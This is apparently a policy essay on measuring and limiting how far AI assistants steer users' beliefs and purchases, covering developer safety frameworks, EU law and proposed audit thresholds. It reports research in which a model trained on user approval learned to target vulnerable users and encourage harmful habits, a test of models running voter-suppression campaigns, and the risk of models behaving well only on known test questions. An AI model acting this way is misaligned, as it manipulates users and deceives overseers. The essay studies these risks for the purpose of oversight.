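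Google checks for significant changes in ability after each round of post-training, which is sensible given how much more persuasive post-training seems to have made GPT-4o. But these checks start from features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and a model can become more persuasive without much change in either. A new system prompt involves no training, so it might not trigger a check.

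### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds manipulation

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. The April update of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three categories and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the update as a whole, and that some praised its clearer risk categories.

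The replacement measures govern what models say and how customers use them. OpenAI could not learn from these measures whether an update had made ChatGPT better at changing its users' minds.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in the EU and California (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It does neither for manipulation, and describes its approach there as being at an early stage. OpenAI therefore has no threshold for manipulation that a test could show a model had crossed.

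OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing before it. This is persuasive for influence operations, since a coordinated campaign leaves traces across many accounts that no test of a single model would reveal. It is less persuasive for an assistant's effect on its own users, because OpenAI could read a million conversations about vaccines without learning what those users would have believed if ChatGPT had answered differently. It could find out after release by keeping a random group of users on the old version and comparing their beliefs with those of users on the new one.

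The framework's general definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. An assistant that led 100 million people to waste $10 each would also cause $1 billion of losses, but it would be hard to call that a single incident.

These rules may change soon. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

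### Anthropic's inconclusive result

Anthropic also has two sets of rules. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not persuasion. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to the summary in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model works on a simulated social media platform where moderators and opponents obstruct it, and one scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic tests a version of the model with reduced safety training so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

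Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a score in the range for its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to be saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart, and because the targets of the voter-suppression campaign were simulated. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they also mean that the test can't show that the model is below the threshold. A better test would measure whether the campaign changed what real people did. For ethical reasons, it would need a harmless substitute for voter suppression, such as persuading volunteers to skip a vote on a fictitious proposal.

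Anthropic's other election tests mostly measure the model's behaviour. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 test prompts, half harmful requests and half legitimate. It also scored 95% for treating opposing political views evenly. This score is more relevant to ordinary users, who seldom ask for election misinformation but may well ask about a party's tax plans. However, it measures the model's text, and the studies of manipulative language described earlier found that such scores predict changes of belief poorly.

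### What European law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its safety chapter sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks in both the code and the template that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew from it. Measure 4.2, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), requires developers to base release decisions on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. The code calls for estimates of each harm's probability and severity, but these can be qualitative.

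Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation, whatever the size of the model. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

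The phrase about a decision someone would not otherwise have made describes a difference between two potential outcomes, as performative power does. But the article doesn't require companies to measure that difference, and the harm condition excludes a lot of steering. The chatbot that hid its intent in the e-book trial would probably not be banned, because steering someone to the wrong novel does little harm.

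The Digital Services Act places duties on the largest services rather than on models. Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on elections, public health and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable and effective measures to reduce these risks. These duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI's assessment will also have to cover its advertising system and how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

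Article 40 lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites. Other researchers can use publicly accessible data, which is of limited help for studying ChatGPT because conversations are private. Neither group gains a right to run experiments on users, but approved researchers could ask for the results of any A/B tests OpenAI has already run.

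Developers test how well a model persuades when instructed to, often using simulated people. The Digital Services Act covers effects in ordinary use, but a company could probably comply by citing expert opinion, complaints and counts of rule-breaking conversations. Neither the code nor the Act requires a causal estimate of the effect on users, so OpenAI could meet both without knowing whether its last update had changed anyone's vote.

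### Strength and severity

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and proposes a simple tool for assessing individual systems, the "Performative Strength vs. Impact Matrix". The matrix plots how strongly a system's predictions influence the world against how serious the consequences are. It is for developers and organisations deciding how much technical or human intervention a system needs.

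One of Fybish and Susnjak's running examples is a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. Suppose it marks 100 patients as almost certain to die, and 80 of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors trust the prediction and withdraw life-saving treatment from 50 of the 100, regardless of who would have lived, and all 50 die. Of the other 50, 40 die. The model has caused ten deaths, and its correct predictions have risen from 80 to 90. They contrast this with a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after leaving. Doctors follow up the high-risk patients and keep some of them out of hospital, which helps the patients but makes the model look less accurate.

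The table places the mortality model on the two axes with two services from the trials described earlier.

| Service | Strength | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that openly persuades people to choose sponsored books | High: 34 more people in 100 choose one | Low: a disappointing novel |
| General assistant that covertly argues about basic income | Apparently low: 1 more person in 100 changes their vote | High: a close vote could go the other way |
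| Model that predicts hospital deaths | High if doctors usually act on it | Very high: avoidable deaths |

The political assistant is the hardest to place. The field experiment could not measure its effect precisely, so a range on the strength axis would represent it better than a single point. A general assistant also needs a separate position for each kind of decision, because it may affect what people buy much more than how they vote.

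Performative power could measure the strength axis but not severity. The hospital examples show that severity has to include whether the effect helps or harms people.

### A sample entry

A steering estimate could fit into an existing assessment as a short entry. Suppose an operator is assessing risks to public health under Article 34 and plans an update that makes its assistant warmer and more agreeable. The updated assistant might agree with people who want antibiotics for a cold, which antibiotics can't cure. The operator randomly assigns users to the current version or the update, and surveys those who asked about treating a cold.

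| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Asked a doctor for antibiotics within a week of the conversation |
| Versions | Current assistant and the warmer update, with no instruction to persuade |
| Sample | 20,000 users of each version |
| Result | Rises from 10.0% to 11.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | An increase of 0.9 to 2.1 points |
| Users whose first message favoured antibiotics (25%) | Rises from 25% to 34% |
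| All other users (75%) | Falls from 5% to 4% |
| Direction | 2.25 points away from the evidence, 0.75 towards it |

The overall result understates the change because the two groups move in opposite directions. Weighting the absolute changes by the size of each group gives

0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.0 points

so the operator's power over this decision is at least 0.03, twice what the overall figure of 1.5 points suggests. The same two products give the last row of the table, since asking for antibiotics for a cold goes against the evidence. If 500,000 users a month ask about colds, the update would lead to a net 7,500 extra requests to doctors each month.

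The entry is weak in one respect, because it relies on what users report. If people who were refused antibiotics are less likely to answer the survey, and the update changes how many people ask, the comparison will be biased. The operator should therefore publish the response rate for each version.

The same table could serve an assessment under the code of practice if the operator added one more comparison. The operator would instruct the model to promote antibiotics and test it on volunteers who learn the truth immediately afterwards. This would show how much further the model could push people if someone tried, whereas the original comparison shows the unintended effect the planned update would have on users.

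## Could a measured number trigger oversight or limit deployment?

An operator could keep an estimate like the one in the antibiotics example within its own risk assessment. A regulator could also require the operator to publish it, use it to choose which services to audit, or use it to block an update's public release. An error does little damage in a published figure, but could keep a useful product from millions of people if it blocks a release.

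### Reporting, auditing and capping

A published figure can be fairly rough. An estimate that an update changes the decisions of 1 to 4 users in 100 is precise enough to distinguish that update from one that changes the decisions of 20. The company could run the test itself, but the regulator should choose which decision and which versions to test, or each company will pick a decision on which it looks harmless. A high figure would have no automatic consequence. Researchers and customers could ask the company about it, and the company would break the rules only by withholding or falsifying the figure.

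*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the training-compute thresholds in existing AI rules rely on numbers that developers report themselves. Outsiders would find a steering estimate even harder to check, so the regulator would need access to the trial's raw data.

Using the figure to trigger an audit requires a threshold and a rule for results close to it. An unnecessary audit wastes money and staff time, but a service that wrongly escapes one may go on misleading people for years, so it makes sense to order an audit whenever the trial can't rule out an effect above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points and an operator measures an effect of 1 point. If the margin of error is 0.5 points, the true effect is probably below 1.5 points, and no audit is needed. If the margin is 1.5 points, the true effect could be as high as 2.5 points, and the service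 is audited. This rule gives operators a reason to run large trials, which have smaller margins of error.

An independent auditor would check the trial and then examine what the trial can't show, such as the system prompt, the training rewards and any contracts with advertisers. ChatGPT will already need an independent audit at least once a year under the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI could be fined if it doesn't comply with the Act (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). So for ChatGPT, a trigger would only determine which subjects the auditor examines most closely. A trigger would matter more for a specialist service with too few users for the Act's strictest duties.

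The threshold would also need regular review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may not work in a year. It cites the amount of computing used in pre-training, a measure that regulators adopted early and that can go wrong. A threshold based on conversations could also become outdated once agents make most purchases.

A cap, the most demanding use of the measure, would be more practical if it applied to the measured effect of each update, since an operator can comply by changing the update. Capping performative power (P) itself would make little sense, because P includes the effects of versions the operator never deploys. An assistant that has earned its users' trust with good advice has a high P, and its operator could reduce P only by losing users or becoming less trusted.

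A regulator should block an update only if its measured effect exceeds the cap by more than the margin of error. With 20,000 users of each version and a decision that about half of them would make, the margin is about 1 point, so an update would be blocked under a 2-point cap only if its measured effect exceeded 3 points. But this gives operators a reason to run small trials, whose wide margins make a breach hard to prove, so the regulator would have to set the sample size and put an independent body in charge of the test. It would also have to compare each update with a version from, say, a year earlier. Otherwise an operator could split a 6-point change into six 1-point updates.

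### What a low average can miss

The most basic objection is that a low estimate can't show that a system has little power to steer people, because the trial covered only some versions of it. Auditors could reduce the problem by testing system prompts chosen at random from a long list of permitted ones. If they tested 59 and none exceeded the threshold, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the prompts on the list would exceed it, assuming each test was accurate. But an operator that wanted to steer people would choose its prompt deliberately, and could pick one of those few.

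A low average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% were vulnerable, meaning they approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If such encouragement caused half of the vulnerable users to relapse, the relapse rate across all users would rise by only 1 percentage point.

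The descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real vulnerable people may be harder to identify. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. If the same proportion of users were vulnerable, a trial of 40,000 people would include about 133 of them, or 67 for each version. With so few, the trial could detect only very large effects on vulnerable users, of about 24 points or more.

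Investigators would need to recruit extra people from groups they expect to be vulnerable, and report the result for the worst-affected group alongside the average. They can't just count the people who changed their minds drastically, because a trial observes each person under only one version and can't show how that person would have responded to another. Reading a sample of conversations with vulnerable users could reveal dangerous advice that even a large trial would miss.

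### Good advice and gamed tests

A cap could also block useful advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that much of AI's influence on people is benign or even beneficial. Suppose a drug company recalls a blood-pressure medicine, and an update raises the share of patients who call their doctor from 10% to 60%. A cap of 2 percentage points on all influence would block the update.

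One fix is to cap only movement away from the evidence. That would allow the recall advice, as long as the experts who assess the evidence keep up with the news. If their assessment predated the recall, the test would count good advice as harmful, so operators would need a quick way to appeal. Questions with no agreed answer, such as tax policy, have no wrong direction to cap, so a large shift there could lead to an investigation instead of a ban.

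Operators might also tune their systems to pass the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. An assistant could similarly give balanced answers to known test questions and slanted answers to others, even if nobody intended to cheat. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to a model's training, the model did better on safety tests, but its harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

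Auditors could make cheating harder by publishing the questions only after the operator has submitted the final version. They could also measure what ordinary users do after ordinary conversations, which is harder to fake than a set of test answers. Neither step would stop an operator from changing the system prompt after the trial, so the comparison would have to continue after release.

### Experimenting on users

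Measuring influence means experimenting on people. In 2014, Facebook researchers caused an outcry when they reported that they had altered the feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them, to study their emotions. A trial of an assistant's financial or medical advice could do much more harm.

The objection is weaker when the trial compares two versions that the operator would have released anyway. Without a trial, the operator would give the new version to everyone and learn less about its effects. But investigators should test deliberately misleading versions only on informed volunteers, as in the antibiotics example.

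Keeping people on an old version can also hurt them. Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding a model from some people provides unbiased data but raises serious ethical concerns in fields such as medicine. If a new version recognises stroke symptoms better, someone left on the old version could die. The comparison group should receive urgent safety fixes, and the trial should stop early if one version proves clearly worse.

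Consent is harder to arrange without affecting the result. People who know a study is about their investments may check the advice more carefully than usual. An operator could instead ask users once for general permission to compare versions, let them withdraw at any time, and publish the results. Random assignment would keep the comparison fair among those who agreed, but these users might be more trusting than those who refused.

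### Who chooses the outcome and the distance?

The choice of outcome or distance can determine which of two services looks more influential. With the earlier 50% cut-off, for example, a small change in confidence can count as a complete change of mind and a much larger one as no change.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that researchers should record the direction and size of belief changes, not only whether people accept an AI's answer. A regulator could require both measures and order an audit if either crossed its threshold. Operators could still dispute the choice of measures, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that the legal relevance of performative power depends on how investigators specify it.

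Regulators already use thresholds with similar weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies three assumptions behind a compute threshold and considers all of them problematic: that regulators can measure compute reliably, that the line separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as AI advances. Regulators can reasonably ask more questions about a service because of a disputed measure, but it is a weak basis for banning an update. Fybish and Susnjak avoid some of the difficulty by considering severity first. Under their scheme, any system whose influence could have severe consequences gets close human governance, however weak that influence appears.

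### Removing the reward for steering

Some limits don't require estimating how far an assistant steers people. A regulator could forbid developers to train an assistant on what users later believe or buy. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a system that chooses content to maximise clicks. The system has an incentive to change users' opinions only if its content affects their opinions and their new opinions affect its reward. A developer can prevent the second effect by rewarding the system for the clicks users would have made with their original opinions.

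*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this into a general training method. The method deals with things, such as political beliefs, that are easy to manipulate and for which nobody can write down a good reward. It rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those that come about by changing such things. A shopping assistant trained this way would get credit for finding a laptop that suits the user's existing needs, but none for persuading the user to want a more expensive one.

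The system might still change beliefs as a side effect, so the method is safe only if undirected influence does little harm. Developers would also need a model of how users change, because beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method has to remove.

Shortening the period over which a system earns rewards may not be enough to stop it from influencing users, though it seems simpler. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example in which influencing a user at first earns a reward of −100, because he objects to it. Once influenced, he values the same action at +100. The total reward is zero over two steps and +100 over three, and it keeps growing with more steps. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore influence him despite his initial objection. The paper finds that a shorter period can remove this incentive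 but create others.

An auditor could check a ban on such rewards by inspecting the training data and code, which is much easier than measuring influence across a population. The ban would also have to cover users' ratings, since approval was the only reward in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and developers would then lose an easy way to find bad answers. It would not cover system prompts, though, and a prompt was enough to make the chatbots in the e-book trial promote sponsored books.

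Operators could also release updates in stages. If an update would mislead 1% of 100 million users, releasing it to a million people first would limit the number initially misled to 10,000. Operators could also keep a permanent comparison group on an older version to detect slow effects and the combined effect of many small updates. Regulators could require both measures without deciding how much influence is too much.

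### Personalisation, alternatives and competition

Limits on personalisation have some support in theory. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2022 that a firm has the most power in their model when it can set a separate rule for each person. Suppose a firm accepts two applicants with scores of 40 and 70, and each would raise their score by up to 20 points to stay accepted. If the firm raises its threshold to 60, the first applicant gains 20 points and the second does nothing. If it raises the threshold to 90, the second gains 20 points and the first gives up. The firm's power, measured as the average change, is 10 points either way. With separate thresholds of 60 and 90, both applicants gain 20 points, so personalisation doubles the firm's power.

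The evidence is weaker for AI persuasion, because tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point in the British political trials. Much of an assistant's usefulness also comes from personalisation. A narrow rule might bar the operator from using a person's stored history to choose which product to promote, but let the assistant use it to answer questions.

Another result in the same paper limits a firm's power by how much better its service is than the alternatives:

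P ≤ 2LΔγ

Δγ is the value of the service to a user minus the value of the best alternative, and L is the largest change in the outcome per unit of cost to the user. If a service is worth $100 and the alternative $80, nobody will spend more than $20 adapting to the firm's demands. When the outcome is the cost itself, L is 1 and P is at most $40. The limit includes a factor of 2 because people may already have spent $20 adapting in one direction, and a new rule could move them just as far in the other. If the alternative's value rises to $95, the limit falls to $10.

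This bound is useful when adapting is a burden, as it is for a website owner who has to rewrite pages to suit an answer engine. It is of little use for advice. Choosing one novel over another takes a reader almost no effort, so L is very large and the bound allows almost any amount of steering.

In the model described earlier, firms' power falls to zero when two of them offer perfect substitutes. Regulators could bring assistants closer to that case by requiring operators to let users move their saved conversations and preferences to a rival. But users in the model know which service is better for them. Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgment, so easier switching might reward the assistant that flatters people most.

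Competition also does little to protect people if rivals push them the same way, because the effects add up, as they do for forecasters. Rival assistants might push the same way because they share an underlying model, sell advertising to the same companies or train on similar user ratings. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested shifted opinions in similar ways. A regulator should therefore add up the effects of services that share an owner or a model before comparing the total with a threshold.

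### A rule for an answer engine

Suppose 2 million people a year ask an answer engine which investment fund to buy. Some funds charge an extra 1% a year for holding the same shares as a cheaper fund, and independent experts agree that the cheaper one is better. Without the engine's influence, 10% of these people would buy one of the more expensive funds within 30 days.

The regulator sets the threshold at a rise of 2 percentage points, which would put 40,000 more people a year into costly funds. If each invests €10,000, together they would pay an extra €4 million in fees in the first year.

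Before releasing a major update, the operator randomly gives some users the new version and keeps others on the version from a year earlier. An independent auditor collects purchase records, with permission, from 30,000 people in each group who asked about funds. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 0.5 points.

| Measured rise in costly purchases | Likely range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
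| 1.0 points | 0.5 to 1.5 | The operator publishes the result and releases the update |
| 1.8 points | 1.3 to 2.3 | An auditor investigates before full release |
| 3.0 points | 2.5 to 3.5 | The operator withholds the update until it has fixed the problem |

A measured rise of 1.5 points or more therefore triggers an audit, and one of 2.5 or more blocks the update. If the true rise were exactly 2 points, the update would escape an audit about 2.5% of the time and be blocked equally often. If it were 3 points, the operator would have to withhold the update about 97% of the time.

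The auditor also divides users into four equal groups by investing experience. The margin within each group is about 1 point, so the regulator sets a higher line of 4 points for each group, and a measured rise of 3 points in any group leads to an audit.

The rule would still miss some serious cases. If the update persuaded one user in 200 to put their life savings into a costly fund, the measured rise would be only 0.5 percentage points, because the test counts purchases and ignores their size. The operator could also record the amounts, but a few very large investments would make the average much less precise.

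An engine that already favoured costly funds a year ago would also pass, since both groups would get the same slanted advice. An engine would pass too if fund companies had used their websites to manipulate its answers, as long as the manipulation affected both versions equally. To detect either problem, the auditor would need a third group that got its answers from a neutral version using only checked sources.

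The rule also would not stop the operator from passing the test and then adding a system prompt that favours a fund company's products. The permanent comparison group would eventually reveal the change, but about 160,000 more people would have asked for advice before the first 30-day results arrived. The regulator could require a new test for any change to the engine's instructions about investments, except urgent corrections. An auditor would then have to check that operators were not using the exception to avoid the test.
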